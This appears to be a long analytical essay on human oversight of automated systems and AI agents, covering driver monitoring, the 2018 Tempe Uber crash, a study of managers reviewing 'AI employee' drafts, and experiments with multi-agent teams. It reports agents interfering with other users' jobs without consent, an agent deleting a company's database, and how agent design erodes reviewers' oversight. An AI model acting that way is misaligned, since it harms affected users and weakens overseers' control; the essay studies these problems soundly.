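Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. People took over more slowly when they were holding a device such as a phone, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already taken over once in the same experiment. Most of these experiments measure take-over time from a warning. Level 2 automation requires the driver to watch throughout and may give no warning, so the driver also has to notice that something is wrong.

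Driver monitoring is meant to help keep drivers attentive. Some cars sense whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, and others track the driver's eyes with a camera. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives a reminder, then stronger warnings, and may finally slow down or lock the driver out of the driver-assistance system.

Such reminders do change drivers' behaviour, but that isn't always enough to prevent a crash. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) reports test-track experiments with a car that drove very reliably but needed supervision. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits, but 21 of 76 drivers still hit the object while looking at it. They apparently expected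 the car to deal with it.

People also learn how to satisfy the monitor. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month. They soon learned to respond before its warnings escalated, but the researchers cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean they were driving more attentively. Monitoring seems worth having, especially to reduce long glances at a phone, but there is much weaker evidence that it keeps people ready to intervene. An office system that records how long a manager has a document open has the same limitation, since it doesn't show whether the manager is thinking about it.

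### The Tempe crash and the moral crumple zone

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber prototype hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person at the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, had to supervise the car throughout. Vasquez had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact.

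The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected a danger of collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but then delayed braking for one second, because Uber had added a delay to prevent false alarms. The audible alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

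The investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for having no adequate way to deal with the complacency that automation produces. Uber had stopped putting a second person in the car some months before the crash. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

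In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) names this distribution of blame after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's other examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes more than their confusing instruments.

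The Tempe crash fits the idea only in part. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, so Vasquez had more control than the term suggests. But the one-second delay, the disabled brakes and the decision to leave one person alone with a monotonous task were all outside Vasquez's control. Given what Bainbridge had written 35 years earlier, Uber should have expected an operator to stop watching eventually.

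A manager who signs off an agent's work can become answerable for every error in it, including those that no one could have found in the time allowed. This formally protects the company but does not improve the work.

### Managers who reviewed work by an "AI employee"

The crumple zone concerns blame after a failure, but reviewers' beliefs about responsibility beforehand may affect how carefully they check work. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with managers in human resources and finance. Wiles is at Boston University, and the co-authors are from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG).

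They first surveyed 1,261 managers. Of these, 31 per cent reported that their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent that their organisation listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflows. In the experiment that followed, 813 managers gave usable responses. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents containing deliberate errors. The documents were identical for everyone in the same field, and only the stated origin differed:

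- Some managers read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool.
- Some read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on the organisation chart.
- Some read that they came from Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

Across the full sample, calling the AI an employee had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Managers caught about 41 per cent of the errors whether the AI was described as a tool or as an employee. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so the result rules out a large average effect but not a small one.

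The results were different among managers whose organisations already listed agents on a chart. The table shows the result when the drafts were attributed to an AI tool and how it changed when the same drafts were attributed to an "AI employee".

| Outcome | All managers, AI tool | Change | Agents on the chart, AI tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 0.48 | −0.004 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
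| Share of errors caught | 41% | −0.4 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
| Asked for another review | 46% | +2.6 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility given to oneself | 59% | −1.7 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
| Responsibility given to the AI | 14% | +3.2 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

The accuracy score, F1, combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were correct. If documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags ten items, seven of them correctly, the manager has caught 35 per cent of the errors, 70 per cent of the flags are correct, and the score is 0.47. The paper's abstract reports a 16 per cent drop in "error catching", but that figure is the fall in F1, which dropped by 0.069 from 0.44. The share of errors caught fell by about 19 per cent. Requests for review rose from 50 to 72 per cent, a relative increase of 44 per cent.

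These figures come from a March 2026 draft labelled preliminary. Later versions seem to have changed little. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* gives 16 per cent from the July version. Heil (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, describes a newer version in which managers in the subgroup detected 17 per cent fewer errors and the other results match the table.

### What the subgroup result can support

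If 23 per cent of the 813 managers were in the subgroup, it had about 190 people, or just over 60 for each description of the drafts, which is too few for a precise estimate. The label's effect on accuracy differed by 0.084 between the subgroup and the other managers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.16. The true difference could therefore be trivial or about twice the reported figure.

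Researchers who look at enough subgroups will find a difference in one of them by chance. The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard et al., 2026), lists field of work, frequency of reviewing and use of AI as factors for balancing the groups, but does not mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan is not public. Heil adds that the split by organisation chart was not the primary one the researchers had registered.

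If the label had the same effect in both kinds of organisation, chance would produce a gap in accuracy as large as the one observed about 3 times in 100, and a gap in requests for review as large as the one observed about 4 times in 1,000. The gaps in responsibility do not meet the usual threshold of 5 in 100. A strict correction for the ten comparisons would lower that threshold to 5 in 1,000, and only the gap in requests for review would meet it.

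The subgroup result is consistent with the null result in the full sample, because a drop of seven points among 23 per cent of managers would lower the overall average by only 1.6 points, well within the margin of error. Wiles and colleagues also checked whether heavy AI use, a job in the technology industry or a large employer produced the same pattern, and none did.

Even if the effect is real, putting an agent on the chart may not cause managers to check less. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, but not which organisations had agents on their charts. Organisations that did were larger on average and had more middle managers in the sample. Their managers might respond to the label because of something else they have in common, such as long experience with agents.

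The descriptions differed in more than the word "employee". Managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, and it makes sense to check a new tool more carefully than an established one. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the human Alex had also been there for six months and managers in the subgroup did not check Alex's work any less carefully.

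The extra requests for review may reflect blame avoidance or sound judgement. According to Heil, the researchers call them a "hot potato" effect, in which managers pass the work on before anyone can blame them for it. Wiles told HCAMag that these managers seemed to feel "it's already not my job". But the experiment rewarded managers for requesting another review if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and penalised them for it if they had caught more. Since the average manager caught about 40 per cent, asking for another review was often the right choice. The draft also measured whether managers asked when they should have, and on that measure the effect of the AI-employee label was more favourable in the subgroup than elsewhere.

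Nobody carried out the extra reviews, so it is unknown whether the final documents would have been worse. If a second reviewer caught 37 per cent of the remaining errors, the reviews would catch about 49 per cent of all errors under either description. With the AI-tool description, the first manager catches 37 per cent and half the documents get a second review. With the AI-employee description, the first manager catches only 30 per cent but 72 per cent of the documents get a second review, so the company would pay for many more reviews to reach the same quality. If the second reviewer also assumed that somebody else had checked, quality would fall.

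Press accounts have made the finding sound broader than it is. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, reported that people caught 18 per cent fewer errors when the work came from an "AI employee", as if this held for everyone in the study. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary of an article in Harvard Business Review, gives the same figure without mentioning a subgroup, but the shifts it gives of nine and eight points in responsibility match the subgroup in the draft. *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust* (2026), from the marketing blog State of Brand, attributes the 18 per cent to managers whose organisations list agents on their org charts. The figure is almost certainly the draft's subgroup result, calculated on a slightly different measure or version of the data.

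The label may still matter in everyday conversation. Krass recounts in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that one manager told the researchers about an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong, people in the manager's organisation ask why Kevin made a mistake. That question leaves out whoever chose the agent, set its permissions and approved its work.

Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for what it does. This would be easy to adopt and would settle who has to check the agent's work, though the experiment did not test it. But an owner without the time to review that work, or the authority to restrict the agent, would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

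### How the design of agents can weaken oversight

Changing a label won't help much if the agent's design makes careful review impractical. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that this is usually the case, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and add several problems that control rooms did not have.

The person who approves an agent's steps is usually also the person trying to get the task done, so checking delays their own work. The agent generates plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and it controls what the reviewer sees and when approval is requested. After many harmless requests, people start approving by habit. They also take shortcuts. Research cited by Mitchell and colleagues found that experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide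 to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Their most distinctive claim is that poor oversight could feed back into the agents:

1. A tired reviewer approves whatever reads smoothly.
2. The developer counts the approval as a sign of good work and trains the next version on it.
3. The new version produces more confident summaries that are easier to skim.
4. Reviewers then find less reason to look closely, and approve even more.

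Each step is plausible, and research on chatbots has found that people prefer models that agree with them. But Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility, and nobody has demonstrated all of it in a deployed agent. A developer could break the loop by training on whether the work later proved correct instead of on approvals.

The evidence that reviewers lose ability is also uneven. Mitchell and colleagues draw on self-reports from developers, studies of other kinds of automation, and an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. The essay study is weak evidence about whether an accountant will miss a false invoice after a year of approving an agent's work. The Polish colonoscopy results are more relevant because they measure what professionals found when working without help.

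The paper's remedies fall into six groups, which cover software design, reviewer training and how reviewers' work is organised. The table gives an example from each, with a likely drawback.

| Remedy | What it involves | Likely drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Friction at the moment of decision | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation | Takes time, and people may resent it |
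| Fewer, better-chosen decisions | The agent works freely within set limits and asks only beyond them | Errors inside the limits get no review |
| Monitoring of reviewers | The company plants known errors and counts how many each reviewer finds | Amounts to surveillance, and people may look only for planted errors |
| Practice | Reviewers regularly do the task without AI | Slower work on those days |
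| Breaks and rotation | Reviewers change tasks before they tire | Needs more trained people |
| Separate roles | The reviewer gains nothing from approving the work | The reviewer may know the work less well |

Some direct experimental evidence supports adding friction to reviews. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, such as having them decide first. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when they were only given explanations. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction will tend to choose a less effective design. The task was a short online exercise, and the benefit might fade once the extra step becomes routine.

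Planted errors are useful for measuring a reviewer because real ones are too rare. If one request in 200 contains a serious error, a reviewer who handles 1,000 requests a month encounters only five such errors, and nobody knows how many they missed. If the company plants 20 more and the reviewer finds 12, their true detection rate is probably between about 40 and 80 per cent. This estimate is rough but good enough to identify a reviewer who has stopped reading. The company must remove every planted error afterwards.

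Mitchell and colleagues don't report testing the six groups together, and some of the monitoring methods are their own untested proposals. An advantage of breaks, rotation and planted errors is that they don't depend on reviewers noticing when they are tired.

### Whether checking cancels the gain from automation

All of these remedies take time, and some may object that a company that checks everything properly might as well do the work itself. If a task takes a person an hour and checking an agent's version takes 20 minutes, the company saves 40 minutes. But if a proper check means redoing most of the analysis, it may take 55 minutes, and correcting a few mistakes would use up the remaining five.

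Confluence (2026) describes a survey by Glean in which 6,000 digital workers reported spending 6.4 hours a week making AI output usable, more than half the time they believed AI had saved them. That figure includes supplying background information and fixing bad answers as well as checking. In the same survey, 69 per cent of users admitted to passing on work they could not explain or stand behind. These figures are only a rough guide, because people are poor judges of how they spend their time and Glean sells workplace AI.

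Skipping a check can be rational for the reviewer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models workers who weigh the effort of checking against its benefit to them, and finds that some delegate too much even when they are attentive and unbiased. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes, 2 per cent of the agent's drafts contain a serious error, and the reviewer would catch 70 per cent of those. If each missed error takes the company 20 hours to deal with, a check saves the company 16.8 minutes on average and is worth doing. If the same error takes up only five hours of the reviewer's own time, a check saves the reviewer 4.2 minutes on average, so the reviewer is better off approving the draft unread.

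Small differences in skill can then produce large differences in behaviour. If each missed error lost the reviewer 1,000 minutes, checking would save time overall only for reviewers who catch more than half the errors. A reviewer who gradually lost skill could therefore go from checking every draft to checking none when their catch rate fell from 51 to 49 per cent.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, also treats their shortcuts as ways of coping with trade-offs and obstacles. On this view, telling reviewers to be more careful achieves little unless the company also makes checking easier or makes them bear more of the consequences of errors.

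Mitchell and colleagues reply at length to three other objections: that people will adapt, that better tools will solve the problem, and that better-aligned agents won't need oversight. Their closest answer to the objection about cost is to reserve human attention for decisions that need it and let software verify whatever it can. Suppose an agent does 100 one-hour tasks, and each takes half an hour to check fully. Checking them all would take 50 hours, half the time the company hoped to save. If ten of the tasks involve something hard to undo, full checks on those ten and ten-minute spot checks on nine others would take six and a half hours.

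The saving depends on putting the right work in the group of ten. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing a routine job in a test environment, and a manager sorting by task would probably have marked that job as safe. Sorting by action works better, because a command to delete a storage volume is hard to undo, no matter what the agent was trying to fix.

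## Which traffic protocols carry over to organisations

The case for borrowing protocols from traffic is an argument by analogy with four premises:

1. Work in an organisation, like a slowdown on a road, passes between participants who respond mainly to what is near them.
2. Failures arise from those responses, even when each participant is competent.
3. Protocols reduced failures in traffic by changing how participants respond or what information they have.
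4. Organisations can make the same changes.

If all four hold, similar protocols should reduce similar failures at work, though a protocol's drawbacks might still outweigh its benefits. Much of the evidence comes from two experiments with teams of AI agents, both published in autumn 2026. Neither included human workers, so neither tested an ordinary workplace where people and agents share tasks.

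### Whether participants respond only to what is near them

An office need not behave like a line of cars, because a driver sees only a few cars ahead, while an office worker can open the shared folder, read the team channel or ask a manager who knows the whole job.

People and agents often fail to act on information they could have had. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different users but share a resource, in 77 scenarios across four simulated environments. It compared a single coordinator agent that receives every user's request with teams in which each user has a separate agent. The agents could message one another in some teams but not in others.

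In one environment, personal assistants arranged a shared food order or booking, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94 to 99 per cent of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request. But the request was in that agent's working context in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs, because agents often committed to an order or booking before a message reached them. The agent honoured the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time when it was in context, and 19 to 36 per cent when it was not. The coordinator honoured such requests about twice as often as the teams that could exchange messages.

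In another environment, urgent patients phoned a fully booked clinic, and an agent had to move a routine appointment to make room. When the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls, teams running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 70 per cent of the time, and the coordinator succeeded 85 per cent of the time. In 80 per cent of the cases where those teams missed the deadline, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end.

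The clinic also partly supports the objection. Its agents shared patient notes and a calendar, and for four of the five models, teams without messaging did at least as well as teams with it. A good shared record can apparently replace many messages. An office is probably most like a line of cars when people learn about a job only from whoever hands it to them.

### Whether the responses cause the failures

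Teams of agents may fail only because the agents are not good enough, in which case better models would solve the problem. Comparing a team with a single agent running the same model is one way to test this. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Aligning AI Teams* with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

In their first task, agents wrote a program to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 patients had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95 per cent would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to miss, and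 by how much.

The team had a project manager and eight coders. The manager divided the program into eight parts, one for each coder, and the coders could not message one another. The table shows how many more sepsis cases a single agent caught than this basic team, in percentage points, and how much four changes to the team helped.

| Model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety document | Team with safety lead | Team with document and lead |
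|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | +5 | +6 | +11 | −1 | +11 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +1 | 0 | +5 | +16 | +19 |
| Opus 4.6 | +35 | −3 | +7 | +38 | +36 |
| Opus 4.7 | +36 | +16 | +16 | +23 | +29 |
| Mythos Preview | +60 | +54 | +54 | +79 | +84 |

Better models did not close the gap between the single agent and the basic team. The gap was largest for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and small for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6.

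Srinivasan and colleagues then had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, for example, the basic teams did all three less often than the single agent. Coders tended to stay within their own part of the program, even when they saw a harm that the same model would have fixed when working alone. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Across the five models, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases on average, and adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the behaviours, so this does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

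The second task supports the premise less well. Agents had to recommend 50 of 90 news articles, balancing the number of views against the amount of misinformation. The single agent's safety score was on average 12 points higher than the team's, but the three behaviours accounted for only about 2 of those points. Most of the harm from working in a team therefore came from something the researchers had not measured. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about 3 points.

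### Whether changing the responses or the information helps

The traffic evidence for the third premise is limited. Stern and colleagues ran each ring-road experiment once, and Hayat and colleagues report a result for one car and one wave. A sceptic could add that a car's speed is much easier to change than a worker's judgement. However, comparable changes have also helped in simulated work, though often only in some settings.

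In the sepsis task, one of the eight coders was the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and able to change any part of it. The safety document was a set of requirements that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The lead and the document each helped on average, but only the combination was reliable across models. Testing the program, noticing missed patients and trying to fix the problem accounted for about three-quarters of the average gain from having a lead, and the attempted fixes made the largest difference. The document barely affected testing, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the agents more cautious when working on their own parts.

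Several sensible-sounding alternatives did not reliably close the gap:

- review of each part by separate reviewers, by the other coders or by the manager, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems
- telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system
- requiring coders to escalate safety concerns to the manager

In the news task the order was different. On average, the lead alone added 1.5 points to the team's safety score, group chat added 4, the document added 5, and the lead and document together added 8.5. In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, and a language model graded them. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above that of a single agent. The results therefore support combining a lead with a document fairly well in these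 teams, but it is less clear which of the two matters more.

A higher safety score does not necessarily mean a better program, since a program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis. With both changes, teams running Mythos Preview caught about 25 percentage points more cases than the single agent, almost certainly at a higher cost. The researchers wanted teams to make the same trade-off as a single agent, but a company might want a different one.

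Paliskara and colleagues also tested lead agents. In one environment, agents working for 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI processing that was too small for all their jobs. Teams running Opus 5 completed work worth 30 per cent of the best possible total, compared with 64 per cent for the coordinator and 7 per cent for teams that could not communicate. Many agents in larger teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead with no jobs of its own helped at every team size, and a lead told to rank jobs by value outperformed the coordinator in teams of four and eight.

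Having a lead did not help the assistants with shared food orders and bookings. Of the failed Opus 5 cases, 46 per cent succeeded when rerun with no change, 47 per cent when only a lead could check out, and 73 per cent when an agent could not check out until it had read its messages. The assistants needed to read their messages before acting, whereas the researchers needed somebody to set priorities for their budget.

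At the clinic, new instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84 per cent. But one instruction told agents to offer urgent patients only same-day appointments, which came close to telling them what they were scored on.

Changing the information that agents share can also help. With the *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025), agents in the beer game told one another how their orders would change if conditions changed, such as ordering five fewer units if a supplier's capacity improved. This is a little like a car sending its acceleration by radio as well as its speed. After customer demand doubled, the supply chain settled within three or four rounds instead of more than ten, and its total cost was $4,251 instead of $7,300. The effect is large, but it comes from one simulated scenario in the paper that proposes the protocol.

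*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) summarises Croson and Donohue's finding that sharing stock levels reduced, but did not eliminate, the swings in human players' orders. Long and colleagues found that telling every agent the current customer demand cut costs by 7 to 38 per cent, depending on the model. When agents instead received five weeks of demand history and an analysis of it, costs fell by 69 per cent for GPT-4o mini, an older model, but more advanced models did worse than with the current figure alone.

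In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) tested teams of an AI agent and simulated human colleagues on 38 data problems from archaeology. An agent working alone scored 0.71 out of 1, while a team with two simulated colleagues scored 0.63. This team's score rose by 0.13 when its members first wrote down who knew what and agreed who had to approve which actions. In teams with one simulated colleague, the gains were too small to be sure of. A language model played the colleagues, so the experiment leaves out much of what makes approval hard for people, such as tiredness and other work.

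### Whether organisations can make the same changes

An engineer can set exactly how strongly a cruise-control system responds to the car ahead, but a manager has much less control over how an employee responds to a colleague's message. A rule that works for people also may not work for AI agents.

Liu's *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* treats groups of agents as partial counterparts of human organisations, with prompts, shared memory and permissions in place of social ties. A hierarchy that saves managers' attention in a human company may only add rounds of summarising among agents, each of which loses some detail. Liu calls the cost of making information usable by the next agent the "contextual transaction cost", and argues that adding agents is worthwhile only if the gains from specialisation, parallel work, diversity and checking exceed this and other costs.

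In Liu's simulation of 8,000 tasks, pipelines, hierarchies and committees all did worse than a single agent, while agents that worked from a shared record of evidence did better. But the efficiency score penalises moving information, so arrangements that move a lot of it are bound to score badly. The ranking was different in runs with real commercial models, 12 for each arrangement. The single agent scored 81 for efficiency and the agents with a shared record scored 45, though their answers were only slightly better than the single agent's. The theory gives a useful reason to check what gets lost at each handoff before copying an organisation chart or a traffic rule, but the results don't yet show which arrangement to use.

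Measurement is a harder problem. A car can measure the gap ahead many times a second and adjust to it, but a company often has no comparable measure of the quality of a piece of work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a randomised field trial. The trial is also the closest thing to a test of handoff rules in a real workplace.

The trial took place in August 2024 among 647 customer-service workers at Taobao, a shopping site owned by Alibaba. Of these, 302 were chosen at random to supervise an AI agent that handled standard chats, while they continued to handle other chats themselves. An algorithm passed a chat to the worker if the agent could not handle the question or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also take over on their own judgement.

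The table compares the agent's chats with similar ones that workers in the control group handled from start to finish. A repeat contact means a customer returned with the same problem within seven days. Ratings run from 1 to 5.

| What happened | Chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm passed on a hard question | 4,879 | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
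| Algorithm passed on a frustrated customer | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker took over first | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points, uncertain | −0.52 |
| Agent finished alone | 3,874 | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The paper's own figures for length differ because they are logarithmic coefficients treated as percentages. For example, the paper reports a 64.6 per cent fall for chats that the agent finished alone.

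Customers in those chats returned no more often than usual, which suggests that the agent solved their problems about as well as a person would have, but they rated it almost a point lower. A company that tracked only one of these measures might give the agent more work or withdraw it, depending on which measure it chose.

Wang and colleagues conclude that early handoffs work better. Frustrated customers tended to reach a worker late in the chat, and the worker then sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. The conclusion is plausible, but the trial randomised which workers had an agent, not when the handoffs happened. The algorithm selected chats that had already gone badly, while the matched control chats presumably included many that went well. Some of the fall in ratings therefore comes from selecting unhappy customers.

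There is better evidence that workers with an agent received slightly higher ratings, by 0.09, in the chats they handled themselves. They also switched away from those chats less often. Full-time supervisors might step in sooner when the agent struggles, but the company would probably lose this benefit, and the supervisors could lose touch with ordinary customers' problems.

Staged autonomy, in which an agent gets more freedom as it proves reliable, has been proposed but apparently not tested in the field. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from what a company allows it to do. It sets out five levels of permission, from tasks that a person starts each time to broad authority within set policies, and predicts that most applications will stay at the first three.

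*Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), which concerns agents that analyse satellite images in a crisis, specifies the evidence needed for each level of autonomy. For example, an agent must succeed repeatedly on replays of past events before it can run a job with several steps. This is demanding because an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has only a 59 per cent chance of passing five independent runs in a row. Whoever will rely on the agent sets the pass mark.

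The fourth premise therefore holds for some protocols more than others. A company can limit the size of an order, or stop an agent from acting before it has read its messages, without measuring quality, but it needs to measure quality if it wants agents to slow down when their work is getting worse.

### Conflicting interests at work

Drivers have different destinations, but nearly all want to avoid a crash, so most obey a give-way rule even when it slows them down. Colleagues may agree on the company's goals and still compete for its budget. In the experiment with the shared processing budget, agents running OpenAI's GPT models or Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did.

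The runs with such interference usually produced more valuable work overall, so a company that judged its agents only by total output would reward behaviour that the affected employees would reasonably resent. A workplace protocol often has to specify whose work matters more, which a rule for avoiding collisions does not.

Sometimes an explicit order of priority is enough. In the fourth environment that Paliskara and colleagues tested, four users wanted their code merged before a release, but there was not time to merge it all. Teams achieved about 80 per cent of the best possible value, compared with just over 90 per cent for the coordinator. Teams reached 97 per cent when they had a lead, knew the release manager's order of priority and dropped the last item. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead, as long as they knew the order. The order worked much like a give-way sign, except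 that somebody first had to decide which user would lose out.

### Agents that make the same mistakes

If two reviewers each miss one error in five, and their misses are independent, they will both miss only 4 per cent of errors. If they run on the same model and miss the same errors, the figure stays at 20 per cent and the second review catches nothing new. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls such shared weaknesses "monoculture collapse" and distinguishes them from conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently.

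Shared errors and copying can be hard to tell apart. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) describes a model with two reviewers in which both produce the same public record. Having the reviewers judge separately would prevent copying but not remove errors they already share. To remove those, a company would need a different AI model, different evidence or a human reviewer.

Identical choices can cause trouble even if each is reasonable. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two resources, and a group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose the first and at least two the second. In one condition all nine agents saw the same random number, and in another each saw a different one. For one model, total requests for the first resource hardly changed, at 160 and 158 out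 of 216. But the different numbers led to more varied choices within each group, and nine of the 24 groups finished all their jobs. Human drivers vary naturally, but a company may have to build some variety into its agents.

### Workflows and models that change

A car can change its speed but not the layout of the road, whereas an agent with enough permissions can change who reviews its work or write the instructions for the next agent. Wang gives the example of a software team that sends routine changes to automated checks and keeps human review for difficult ones. If the team judges this arrangement only by the cases people review, it will miss the failures among the routine changes.

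In Wang's simulations, keeping all past evidence about which workflow was best raised the net value per task from 0.452 to 0.480 while conditions were stable. After the best workflow changed, the old evidence delayed the switch to the new one. A team that lets agents revise its workflow therefore needs a rule for discarding old results. It would be sensible to keep that rule, and any safety limits, outside the agents' control.

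Model updates create a similar problem because they change the behaviour people have learned to expect from an agent. The single agent's advantage on the sepsis task ranged from 1 to 60 percentage points across five models from one company, so experience with one version is weak evidence of how a team running the next will behave. The mixed results from sharing demand history suggest that even a helpful protocol may need to be dropped after an upgrade. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) followed four members of a scientific team as they built an agent workflow between March and June. It also warns that what people and agents establish while working together may not persist.

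Protocols are safer when they don't depend on predicting the agent. A cap on orders works whether an agent orders too much because it misread a warning or because an update made it take more risks. A rule that gives an agent more freedom because last year's version did well is much less safe. A company using staged autonomy should therefore repeat the tests after each significant update, even though this will slow adoption.

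### The protocols compared

The table pairs each traffic protocol with its nearest workplace equivalent. "Empty" means that there is no direct test to report.

| Traffic protocol | Traffic failure it reduced | Kind of traffic evidence | Nearest workplace equivalent | Evidence for the equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One car holding the average speed | Stop-and-go waves | Ring-road tests and one wave on a motorway | A cap on how much one agent can order or request | Simulated supply chains: costs 3 to 41% lower, depending on the model (Long and colleagues) |
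| Target speeds from a central planner | Stop-and-go waves | Motorway test of 100 cars, with few published results | A lead who sets priorities | Simulated agent teams: helped with a shared budget but not with shared orders (Paliskara and colleagues) |
| Cars sharing data by radio | Slowdowns that grow along a line | Calculation, simulation and small road tests | Telling others how one's orders would change | One simulated supply chain: cost 42% lower (*Ripple Effect Protocol*) |
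| Reserved time slots at junctions | Conflicts over who goes first | Mainly simulation | A check for conflicting requests before an agent acts | Simulated agent teams: 73% of failed cases succeeded, against 46% when simply rerun (Paliskara and colleagues) |
| Displays that announce what a car will do | Pedestrians misreading the car | Virtual-reality experiments, in which wrong displays misled people | A status showing whether an agent has taken on a request | Empty |
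| A car that blocks drivers who bully it | Repeated bullying | One online game | An agent that refuses favours to people who have misused it | Empty |
| Reminders and takeover warnings | Inattention, only in part | Simulator and test-track studies | Early escalation from an agent to a worker | One field trial, which did not randomise the timing (Wang and colleagues) |
| Limits on where a car may drive itself | Empty | Empty | Staged autonomy | Empty: proposals only |

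The Alibaba trial is the only entry in the last column that involved real workers. The others used only agents, so they don't show whether employees would follow, ignore or work around the protocol. Reminders and takeover warnings were also among the less successful protocols on the road.

Adding a safety lead together with a safety document is among the better-tested changes to agent teams, but the table omits it because traffic has no close counterpart. A central planner also covers more than a single car, but it sets speeds and does not make anyone responsible for safety. Drivers rarely need someone in that role, because they would be hurt in a crash themselves. A coder, however, may finish one part of a program correctly and never find out that the whole program misses sick patients.

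The empty cell for status displays would be one of the easiest to fill. In the teams that Qadri and colleagues studied, people sometimes saw the agent react to a request and wrongly assumed that the agent was dealing with it. A company could have the agent mark each request as "taken on" or "not taken on" in a randomly chosen half of its team channels, then compare how many requests in each half were still unanswered at the end of the day. It should also check how often the agent marks a request as taken on and then does nothing, since people who trust the label will stop checking for themselves.
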